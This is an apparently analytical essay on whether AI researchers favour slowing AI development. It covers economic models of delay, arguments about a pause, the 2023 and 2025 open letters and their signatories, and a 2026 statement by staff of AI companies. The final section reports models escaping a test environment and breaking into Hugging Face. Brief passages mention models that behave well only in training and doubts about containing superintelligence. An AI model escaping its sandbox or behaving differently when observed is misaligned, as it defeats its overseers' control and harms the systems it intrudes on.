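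Economists have studied a similar trade-off. Charles Jones of Stanford became interested in it because AI developers themselves acknowledge that the technology might be more important than electricity and more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise*. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner chooses how long to use AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause human extinction in any given year.

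How much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value. A second doubling of income usually improves a person's life less than the first, while extinction would take away everything. Someone who soon gets little satisfaction from extra income should therefore accept very little risk for growth. In Jones's model, longer lives justify much more risk, because AI then removes one cause of death while adding another. A researcher who hopes mainly for higher productivity therefore has a weaker reason to hurry than one who hopes for a cure for dementia.

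Such models are fragile. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's work to include pauses that make AI safer. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the results on pausing. With the corrected code, some pause is best in cases where the original results had favoured not pausing.

Some made-up numbers can illustrate the disagreement about delay. Suppose a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%, raising the chance of a good outcome from 90% to 91%. The field could fall a year behind by working at four-fifths of its current speed for five years, the period in the AI Impacts question. But the delay would also destroy a share *c* of a good outcome's value. It is worthwhile only if 0.91 × (1 − *c*) > 0.90, so *c* must be less than 1 − 0.90/0.91, or about 1.1%.

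Marta, the invented researcher from earlier sections, accepts all these numbers. She cares about every generation that might live after a good outcome, and a future of many thousands of years loses almost nothing by starting a year late. For her, *c* is far below 1.1%, so she wants the delay.

Her colleague Pavel, also invented, accepts the same risks of 10% now and 9% after a year's delay, but counts only people who are alive today. Anyone who dies during that year misses the benefits. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year, so waiting loses about 2.5% of the value, which outweighs the gain from lower risk. Average life expectancy would be 1,260 years with an immediate launch (90% of 1,400) and about 1,244 after a year's wait. If each year of safety work removes a tenth of the risk, as here, a one-year delay is worthwhile in this model only when the initial risk is above about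 20%.

However, Bostrom's death rate is too high for a one-year delay, because he spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die several decades from now. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. Even Pavel should then accept the delay, since 0.8% is less than 1.1%.

He should change his mind again if he thinks the initial risk is lower. The table shows the largest loss a year's delay could cause and still be worthwhile, assuming the year always removes a tenth of the risk.

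| Risk without delay | Risk after a year's delay | Delay pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 18% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 45% | 9.1% |

The limit is 0.5% if the risk of an extremely bad outcome is 5%, the median answer from AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. That is below the 0.8% of people who die each year. A researcher can therefore take a 5% risk seriously and still oppose a delay without contradicting herself, if she cares mainly about people alive today and expects AI to save most of them. She would need to be quite confident about the medical benefits, though. If she expects AI to prevent only half of deaths, the share of people it would save each year is about 0.4%, which is below the limit, and the delay is worth it.

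Grace doubts that slowing AI would do so much harm, even to people alive now. She thinks existing techniques, applied to medicine, could do a lot for health and longevity without AGI. If society slowed only the most general systems, patients might lose little.

Some of Bostrom's readers object to counting life-years at all. In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, one pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another replied that people care about their parents too, which is a reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks that concerns for older and younger relatives roughly cancel out. He also stresses that he has left out future generations, so his results don't show which timing is best overall.

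Even someone who puts future generations first shouldn't wait for perfect safety, since a war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these dangers against the risk of launching AGI. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. So a researcher who cares about the long-term future may not oppose the current pace if she thinks the remaining risk from AI is small or hard to reduce.

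### Whether delay makes AI safer

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a pause would increase the risk, whereas the illustration assumed that a year's delay reduces it. Belrose wrote the essay in reply to calls for a pause such as the Future of Life Institute's letter.

Belrose first argues that safety researchers need capable systems to study. Engineers make complex products safe by observing failures, correcting them and checking the result. During a pause, researchers could do this only with GPT-4 and weaker systems, which in her view they could already control fairly well. She cites the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, much of which she considers useless or misleading.

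She is also optimistic about what researchers can do with real systems, because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, while nobody can inspect or adjust each connection in a child's brain. She expects training to remove harmful plans because they don't help a system earn approval. Several readers disagreed, and one argued that current methods cannot reliably distinguish a system that will behave well everywhere from one that behaves well in training but would act against people elsewhere. The disagreement is partly about pace, because someone who trusts the usual cycle of testing and correction has less reason to want extra time.

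The argument that researchers need capable systems to study is much stronger against a pause than against slower progress. If progress slowed, researchers would still get stronger models and have longer to study each one. The argument is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because a pause today would leave researchers with systems far more capable than GPT-4.

Bostrom argues that a month of delay would help most just after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely. He expects safety work to advance moderately until AGI is ready, very rapidly for a few weeks or months once researchers have the actual system, and then more and more slowly. His argument depends on these rates, which nobody can measure yet. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in some of his scenarios developers should even speed up at first to reach the period of rapid safety gains sooner.

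A researcher who agrees with Bostrom could answer "somewhat faster" in a survey today and still support a pause at a later stage. But this plan requires companies to stop when their product is most valuable and their competitors are close behind. Bostrom admits that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for one of them to wait alone. Grace had come across the idea of saving the delay for later and thought it plausible, but she knew of no decisive analysis for or against it.

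Belrose's second point is that a pause would create a capability overhang, meaning unused potential that could make progress jump when the pause ends. If companies stop training larger models while chips keep improving, they can train much more powerful ones as soon as the pause ends. She assumes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so the same money would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. A sudden jump would be dangerous because developers would have less time to notice and correct problems, and could no longer rely on slightly weaker systems to help.

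The size of the jump depends heavily on the length of the pause. At the same rate of improvement, chips would be only about 15% better value after six months and 32% after a year. Companies could also add to the overhang by stockpiling chips or developing better training methods. But better chips alone are a weak argument against a short pause, though the argument becomes much stronger if the pause is long.

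Governments could also reduce the overhang by slowing chip production or by lifting the pause gradually. But Belrose thinks chips have too many other uses for governments to restrict research on them, and she expects political pressure to make the end of a pause abrupt. A steady slowdown wouldn't hold back a decade of growth or need to end abruptly, though it would still leave some overhang if chips improved faster than companies could use them.

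### Whether others would slow down too

Belrose also argues that the least careful developers would gain from a pause. If the United States and some allies paused, other governments would have reason to attract the industry. Developers who cared least about safety could work remotely for laboratories abroad, or secretly at home using computers in other countries. The first dangerous systems might therefore come from the people least prepared for them. Bostrom adds that a pause with an exception for national security could shift research to the military, where the public would know less about it.

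Supporters of slowing often reply that all countries would lose from a catastrophe, so all share an interest in avoiding one. Grace explored this with a simple two-player game. A player who builds a powerful system loses one unit, but if only one player builds, that player takes ten units from the other. If there is no risk of disaster, each player does best by building, whatever the other does.

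Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. The table shows what a player can expect on average.

| | The other player refrains | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

A player should now copy the other, refraining if the other refrains and building if the other builds. An agreement not to build can last, because neither side gains by breaking it. Repeating the calculation for other probabilities shows that copying is best when the risk is between 45% and 90%. Below 45%, each player should always build.

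Few researchers put the risk as high as 45%, but the threshold depends on how bad the disaster is. Grace chose the numbers for simplicity, and the loss from extinction would surely be more than ten times the cost of building the system. If the loss were 100 units instead of ten, copying the other side would be best once the risk reached about 8%. So a country that takes even a fairly small risk of extinction seriously might keep an agreement, as long as it believes the other side will too.

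Belrose thinks it unlikely that every government will accept the pessimists' view of the danger, and she notes that people in China are among the most optimistic about AI. Even a well-enforced global pause would worry her, because the authority needed to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny. When a reader proposed a temporary pause as a step towards international regulation, she replied in the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire* that nobody can assume the pause will lead to that regulation. Another reader agreed that the crux is whether other countries would join.

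Grace goes further and questions whether a careful developer should race even against a reckless one. In one of her more detailed models, uncontrolled AGI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent spends nothing on safety, and half of the careful side's safety work also protects the opponent's system. Under these assumptions, the careful side should work only on safety, even though that gives up any chance of winning. Slightly different assumptions could reverse the result, and Grace says that these models probably aren't very good. Still, they show that the existence of a rival doesn't by itself prove that faster is better.

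AI Impacts told respondents to assume that all projects would change speed equally, so these arguments about rivals don't apply to its question about pace. The drawbacks of delay are still relevant, as are doubts about whether slower progress would improve safety.

### Whether pace matters at all

Some researchers have no strong view on the benefits or drawbacks of delaying AGI because they don't expect it soon. In Field and colleagues' interviews, 16 participants had technical doubts about explosive growth in AI capabilities. Shortages of computing power came up in 11 interviews and shortages of data in five. A doctoral student doubted that today's language models could come up with groundbreaking ideas, partly because even experts can rarely recognise such an idea in advance.

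If AGI is decades away, slowing the field over the next five years would probably do little to make AGI safer, because researchers would not yet know what kind of system they need to control. Doctors and engineers would also wait longer for useful tools. Bostrom adds that pausing too early could make a later pause harder, because people would remember the first one as pointless.

The best reply is that nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and governments can take years to pass a law or negotiate a treaty. If they wait until AGI is clearly close, they may have no time left to do either. This is a good argument for preparing early but a weaker one for slowing progress early. A researcher could accept it and ask for better monitoring of AI companies instead of slower progress, much as many of the interviewed researchers did.

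Others may see pace as the wrong issue because, like many survey respondents, they worry mainly about misuse. Criminals can already use existing models for fraud, and they would still have those models if development slowed. Laws against fraud and limits on who can use a model can work however fast AI develops. Better AI might even help people defend themselves, so Bostrom counts longer exposure to present dangers among the possible downsides of a pause.

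But speed can make misuse harder to manage. Banks, schools and police forces have less time to adjust if companies release models with new abilities every few months rather than every few years. The participants who feared that society would fall behind were making this point, which doesn't depend on believing in AGI. How much extra time helps probably varies with the threat. A company can send out a software update within days, whereas a new vaccine usually takes much longer. A researcher who fears engineered viruses therefore has more reason to want a slowdown than one who fears fake reviews.

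### Reasons on record and suspected motives

Researchers gave some of these reasons themselves, while others are only plausible explanations of survey answers. The table shows who has given each reason and whether it could affect an answer to AI Impacts' pace question if respondents followed the instructions.

| Reason | Who has given it | Relevant to AI Impacts' question? |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing gives more time for safety work and institutions | Grace; many interviewees feared that society would fall behind | Yes |
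| Slowing postpones benefits | Bostrom; a few interviewees, about limits that come too early | Yes |
| Safety research needs capable systems | Belrose, Bostrom and people Grace spoke to | Yes |
| A pause creates an overhang | Belrose and Bostrom | Only if chips and methods keep improving faster than AI companies can use them |
| Less careful developers would take the lead | Belrose and people Grace spoke to | No |
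| AGI is too far off | Survey respondents and sceptical interviewees, without a direct link to pace | Yes |
| Misuse is the greater danger | Survey respondents, without a direct link to pace | Yes |

Belrose, Bostrom and Grace chose to write about the subject, so they may have stronger views than a typical conference author. Grace spoke mostly to people in the AI safety community. A survey team could learn much more by adding an open question that asks respondents why they chose their answer about pace.

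Grace also suspects that some people have motives they are less willing to defend. Some hope that advanced AI will arrive in time to save their own lives. Others dislike appearing to oppose technology, enjoy the intellectual challenge of building minds, or don't want to obstruct their friends' work. She heard some of these motives in conversation and inferred others, and she doesn't estimate how common they are.

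Critics of the industry often suggest that researchers oppose restraint because their careers and income depend on progress. This is reasonable, but the evidence is limited, and the surveys by Schuett and colleagues and by Field included too few company staff to settle the question. Sceptical interviewees thought that the need for investment encourages companies to exaggerate what their systems can do, but that doesn't show what the companies' researchers believe about risk.

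Other evidence counts against the idea that financial interests shape researchers' views. The interviewees who expressed little concern about automated AI research were mostly academics, not company staff. Most respondents to AI Impacts' survey probably own no shares in a frontier company, and some company employees have since asked for ways to slow the field. Academics' careers also depend on grants, which depend on interest in AI, but a moderate slowdown might not threaten those grants.

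Self-interest can also be a reason to want slower progress. In six interviews, participants worried that AI would take people's jobs or make them irrelevant, and one professor thought that companies would need fewer researchers once AI could improve itself. By Bostrom's reasoning, people who are young, healthy and well paid, as many AI researchers are, should accept a longer delay than others because they are likely to live through it and have more to lose if AI goes wrong. To test properly how employment affects researchers' views on pace, someone would have to ask the same people before and after they join or leave a frontier company.

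## The open letters of 2023 and 2025 and who signed them

Unlike a survey team, an organisation running an open letter writes down an opinion first and then looks for people willing to sign it. The Future of Life Institute ran one in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, and another in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a one-sentence statement about extinction that did not ask anyone to slow down.

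### The request for a six-month pause

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. According to the Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the other signatories learned of the letter only when the Institute asked them to sign. The letter is dated 22 March but became public about a week later.

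The proposed pause was to last at least six months and cover the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It had to be public and verifiable and include all the important developers. If companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium.

During the pause, companies and independent experts would agree on safety rules that outside auditors would check. The rules would have to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, public tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks on AI-generated content, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute admitted in its FAQ that these measures would take longer than six months, but hoped that a pause would create the political will for them.

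The letter also demands, with no time limit, that developers build powerful systems only once they are "confident that their effects will be positive and their risks will be manageable". Read literally, this is closer to a conditional halt than to a pause, because six months might pass without anyone gaining that confidence. Everyone who signed the letter endorsed both demands.

In 2026 the Institute's website showed 31,810 signatures, but we can't tell how many came from AI researchers. On 31 March 2023 the Institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors, but did not say what the professors taught. The AI researchers who signed included Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Other signatories included Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, a professor of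 psychiatry and an emeritus professor from a business school.

### What early signatories wanted

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of these people why they had signed and reported the answers in *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions (26%), 21 through interviews and the rest through a form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads.

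Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe any signatory expected one. One signatory had not read the whole letter, and some disliked the text. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, and Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line".

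Most signatories wanted to draw attention to AI's risks. Some wanted to help the developers themselves, whom they saw as trapped in a competition that no company could leave on its own. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Others wanted to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but regulators would. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, would have accepted the moratorium's failure as long as the public heard about the risks and the proposed regulations.

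A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario described in parts of the letter. They talked more about misinformation, fraud, job losses, the power of a few companies and people's emotional attachment to chatbots. Winfield objected to the poor pay and conditions of the people who moderate content for technology companies. Several compared AI development unfavourably with older kinds of engineering, and Barto pointed out that civil engineers do not build a new type of bridge and then let the public try it.

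Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that they wrote their study for a university course, that it was not peer reviewed, and that its sample was exceptionally small and biased. The Institute had personally approached hundreds of prominent researchers and industry figures weeks before the letter was published, and most of the interviewees were among the earliest signatories. People who found the letter online later may have had other motives, including a more literal wish for a pause.

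### What a signature is evidence of

The interviews are much stronger evidence about whether signatories expected a pause than about whether they wanted one. Several interviewees did want it. Reiner thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit", and an anonymous respondent struggled to think of a technology that would not have benefited from a six-month break. Struckman and Kupiec do not count how many wanted the pause, how many were indifferent and how many thought it a mistake.

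The signatories favored a wide range of policies. James Koppel, a software researcher, wanted far more than a six-month pause. He thought no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was reason enough not to try. Perilli did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, but wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data and methods. Barto wanted strong regulation of industry that left research alone. Vardi and Phillip Isola of MIT raised the idea of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

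Low expectations of a pause probably made signing easier, too. A researcher who was sure that none would follow could sign to start a debate without deciding whether she wanted a pause. If a government had been about to impose one, she would have had to think harder about its drawbacks, and some signatories might not have signed.

Everyone who contributed to the study agreed that AI should not have been developed at an unrestrained speed at that time. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document and that he had judged it as a whole. His signature, and probably many others, are better evidence of a general wish for more caution than of support for a six-month pause on large training runs.

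### Researchers who opposed the pause

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, argued against the pause together in an online discussion in April 2023. Ng thought it was a terrible idea. He expected that some companies would not stop voluntarily, and he feared the precedent governments would set by stopping a new technology they did not yet understand. LeCun accepted regulation of products that reach the public but saw no reason to delay research, especially when nobody had a design for human-level AI that researchers could use the time to make safe.

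LeCun's distinction matters for this letter because its signatories asked companies to stop training models, which is research and development, not to stop selling them. Barto shared much of LeCun's worry about regulating research but still signed, so people with similar views on regulation could make opposite decisions about the letter.

The Future of Life Institute had already answered some of these points. It believed that the companies would like to pause but felt too much competitive pressure, which a joint public commitment would remove. It thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up. It cited as a precedent the scientists who stopped some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s and then agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference. That comparison is weaker than it looks because the biologists were mostly academics, while the companies training large models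 in 2023 had investors and commercial rivals.

### The objection about present harms

Other critics wanted more control over AI companies, but thought the letter drew attention to the wrong dangers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, called their reply *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors also objected, although the Institute had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models to support the letter. They argued that the harm came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data, rather than from imagined powerful machines.

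*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which reviews the dispute, reports that virtually all critics thought the 2023 letters failed to adequately address AI's current effects on society. Some accused prominent signatories of trying to hold back competitors for financial gain. It was fair to ask whether this was true of Musk, who launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, because a pause on models beyond GPT-4 would have given OpenAI's rivals time to catch up. But financial gain is a poor explanation for why professors signed, since most of them had no competing product to sell.

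The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges". It called discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power, job losses and environmental damage serious problems, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for American action on misleading claims about AI. But the critics had a point about the body of the letter, which warns of propaganda and automation but does not mention discrimination or environmental damage. Its most dramatic questions are about nonhuman minds that might replace people.

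Judging by the interviews, this dispute seems to have been partly a misunderstanding about who had signed. Vardi wanted to deal with "the clear and present danger", and Winfield's complaints about content moderators could have come from one of the letter's critics. Signatories and critics still disagreed about tactics. People like Winfield hoped that a dramatic request would draw attention to all the risks, while the critics expected most of that attention to go to the frightening and distant ones.

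### What happened during the six months

No pause took place in 2023. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that his company was not yet training GPT-5, but it continued to develop GPT-4. In May, Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Google was therefore training the kind of model the signatories had asked companies not to train, within the six months they had named. Governments did not impose a moratorium either. A year after the letter's publication, Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Institute, still wrote of an "out-of-control and unregulated race" in *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024).

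The letter was more successful at getting attention. The Future of Life Institute reported that within days UNESCO had used it to press governments for faster action on AI ethics. In October 2023 the US government ordered companies to report their largest training runs and computing clusters, a requirement similar to the tracking that signatories had requested. It is hard to know how much the letter contributed to the order, since GPT-4 itself had alarmed many officials. A new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

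Its effect on companies is just as uncertain. Reiner believed they had slowed somewhat, but admitted that nobody could know whether they would otherwise have gone faster.

### A sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories want the world to treat the danger that AI could wipe out humanity as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no request to pause, slow down or regulate anything. Someone could sign it and still want faster progress, for example so that careful companies reach advanced AI before careless ones.

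The Center explained in *Statement on AI Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe dangers of AI, and that it hoped to open up discussion. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on an online forum, expresses the hope that extinction from AI will become an acceptable topic in public debate.

More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (n.d.) by the first day, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). It is the only one of the three texts for which the share of signatories who are AI researchers can be roughly estimated. About 310 of the roughly 690 people listed (45%) are labelled "AI Scientists".

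The labels are imprecise. A director of marketing science at Meta appears among the AI scientists, and the chair of Stanford's computer science department appears among "Other Notable Figures". The second label also suggests that the Center listed only prominent signatories. The 45% therefore describes a selected list and can't be generalized to all supporters of the statement.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the statement's signatories. They ran three of the companies that a pause would have affected most. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

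At least six of the people who had explained their pause signatures to Struckman and Kupiec also signed the extinction statement, including Barto, Isola, Rosman and Vardi. Vardi had told the students in April that "Doomsday is not upon us". The two positions can be consistent, since a risk can deserve priority without being close or likely, just as governments prepare for nuclear war without expecting it next year. We therefore can't infer from a signature on the statement how likely the signer thinks extinction is.

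The statement's lack of a request also drew criticism. *Measuring the Machine* cites Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who observed that some of the main signatories had the power to enact a pause themselves. Her remark fits the three chief executives well, since they could have stopped training their own largest models on any day and signing committed them to nothing. Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of technology, called the statement "openly regulatory interference". The same review calls both texts of 2023 "Pause letters", although the statement did not ask for a pause.

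Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, answered the complaint about present harms much as the Institute had. He wanted governments and companies to deal with misuse and misinformation now and also prepare for worse dangers. He compared AI to pandemics, which few people thought about before COVID-19.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched its next major text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until a broad consensus of scientists holds that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the work.

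The scope of the prohibition depends on the word "superintelligence", which the Institute has defined in two ways. On the statement's website, it means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. The Institute's press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. A system that beat every person at two-thirds of such tasks and failed at the rest would meet only the press release's definition.

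The statement also does not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, who would measure it or what share of the public must agree. If the standard for consensus is high, researchers' disagreements about safety could keep the prohibition in place for decades. Requiring public agreement goes beyond anything in the pause letter, because it would let the public block a system that every scientist considered safe.

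Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. But Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, said in the same press release that experts want to ban a race to superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to build superintelligence at all, and Harari called it completely unnecessary. Russell cared most about the conditions under which work could go ahead, while Fry and Harari would presumably be content if those conditions were never met.

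Hardin also presents the proposal as an alternative to slowing AI down, under which companies could still build controllable tools for medicine, energy and education. A researcher who signed the statement could therefore still want faster progress in her own field, but she could hardly support building superintelligence as soon as possible.

The 2025 signatories are a much broader group than those of 2023. Bengio, Hinton and Russell signed, along with five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The Institute's website showed 134,015 signatures in 2026. Neither the press release nor the statement gives the number of AI researchers among them, but by a narrow definition they must be a small share. Even if all 19,874 authors AI Impacts tried to reach in December 2024 had signed, they would make up only 15% of the total.

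### False names and uncertain totals

Somebody shared the pause letter on social media before the Future of Life Institute was ready to publish it, and people added names without permission, some of them maliciously. The false signatures included those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and of LeCun, who then said publicly that he had not signed and disagreed with the letter's premise. The institute improved its checks and stated that all the signatories at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not say the same about the thousands of names further down.

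Struckman and Kupiec wrote in May 2023 that the letter had more than 50,000 signatures, but the Institute's later figures are far lower. Perhaps the higher figure included unchecked signatures, and the Institute removed or never published many of them.

| Text | Signatures | Date of count | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | More than 50,000 | May 2023 | Unknown |
| | More than 30,000 | March 2024 | Unknown |
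| | 31,810 | 2026 | Unknown |
| Extinction risk | More than 350 | 30 May 2023 | Unknown |
| | About 690 on the list | Undated | About 310 |
| Superintelligence | More than 2,000 | 22 October 2025 | Unknown |
| | 71,390 | Undated | Unknown |
| | 134,015 | 2026 | Unknown |

The launch-day figure for the superintelligence statement comes from The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the total soon passed 50,000. A later total of 71,390 included 5,000 signatures from a petition by the campaigning organisation Ekō. People who signed on both websites may have been counted twice, unless the Institute compared the two lists.

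The Center for AI Safety was more careful with the extinction statement and confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. An email check proves only that someone controls an address. That is good evidence when the address belongs to a university or company, but someone with a private address could still invent a name and job. The risk is small for famous signatories, who would soon complain about a false signature, as LeCun did. It is greater for little-known people, because nobody would think to ask them whether they signed.

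## Statements by AI company staff on pacing development

Nonprofits organized the 2023 and 2025 letters, which people from many professions signed. "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, was open only to employees of frontier AI companies. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that during a test its models escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Anthropic announced similar break-outs about a week later, and both companies paused some testing while they added safeguards, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

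### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) contains two short paragraphs of argument and a single request for US support in building technical and governance tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories do not say how fast development should go, what should trigger a slowdown or who should decide. A technical tool might be a way for outsiders to check how much computing power a company uses for training, and a governance tool might be an agreement on who can order a slowdown and when it ends. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but commented that the phrase about pacing needed much more clarity.

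Like Axios, other outlets confused preparing to slow AI with slowing it. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, wrote that staff had urged the government to slow development, and The Straits Times wrote of slowing the release of the most advanced models.

The nonprofits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, Axios reported. OpenAI then said that the world might need to pace AI in the future, and Anthropic supported the statement. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately reply. Because OpenAI could have steered the wording towards terms it found acceptable, its endorsement is weak evidence that it would accept a binding limit.

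Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies extinction risk from AI, found the text too soft. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is likely to collapse and begin their joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also doubted that "security measures", one of the things the signatories want time for, could contain a superintelligence. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and right.

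### Who signed

On the first day the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list, also under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. It contains 1,134 signatories, most of them from two companies:

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The total later reached at least 1,324, the figure on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed. So did Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and the younger company Thinking Machines. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also names Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Altman did not sign. Mowshowitz noted that staff of Elon Musk's company xAI were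 conspicuously missing.

The list also includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer. Almost a quarter (267) signed anonymously, so outsiders can see their employer but not their job.

The LinkedIn headcounts that Andrew Trask collected are too rough to estimate what share of staff signed, because they depend on what people write in their profiles. Trask also counted signatures by searching the page for each company's name, which can count a person twice when an entry reads "Google DeepMind, Google". Some Google signatories work outside DeepMind, including one at Google Cloud, although his headcount seems to cover only DeepMind. The figures are still good enough to show that signatories were a minority. Even if Anthropic had only half as many employees as LinkedIn shows, fewer than one in five would have signed by the first evening.

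### Automated research and the race between companies

The signatories' main worry is that AI systems will soon do most of the work of AI research. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote that the models do more of this work every month, including designing and analyzing experiments. He thought this had already made progress much faster, and he didn't know where the acceleration would stop. His colleague Alex Cloud was writing his own code a year earlier but now gives Claude general instructions. Both men were describing their own work rather than measuring the change, but they were well placed to notice it.

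This could become hard to manage. Suppose one generation of models takes a year to develop, and each generation lets researchers build the next in half the time. The next three generations would take six months, three months and six weeks, and all later ones would also arrive within two years of the start. A safety team that needs four months to test each generation would fall behind from the third onward. Nobody knows whether the time would keep halving. Some of the researchers interviewed in 2025 expected shortages of computing power or data to prevent it, and the signatories call the size of the acceleration hard to predict.

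Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, thought that safety teams were already struggling. He wrote that they have to "sprint" every few months to deal with new risks and will eventually face a problem that needs more time.

A company that slowed down could lose customers to its competitors, and someone else might still build the dangerous system. As in Katja Grace's two-player game, an agreement to slow down could last only if each side believed the other would keep it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped the statement would help, arguing that coordination becomes possible once people at all the companies, in China as well as the United States, know that the others want to slow down too.

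Competition law is another obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned it, and it helps explain why the signatories turned to a government. The signatories disagreed about which part of coordination would be hardest. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, thought that the American companies could reach an agreement fairly easily and that rivalry with China was a much larger danger. Michael Thiessen of Google thought China had shown that it wanted to cooperate.

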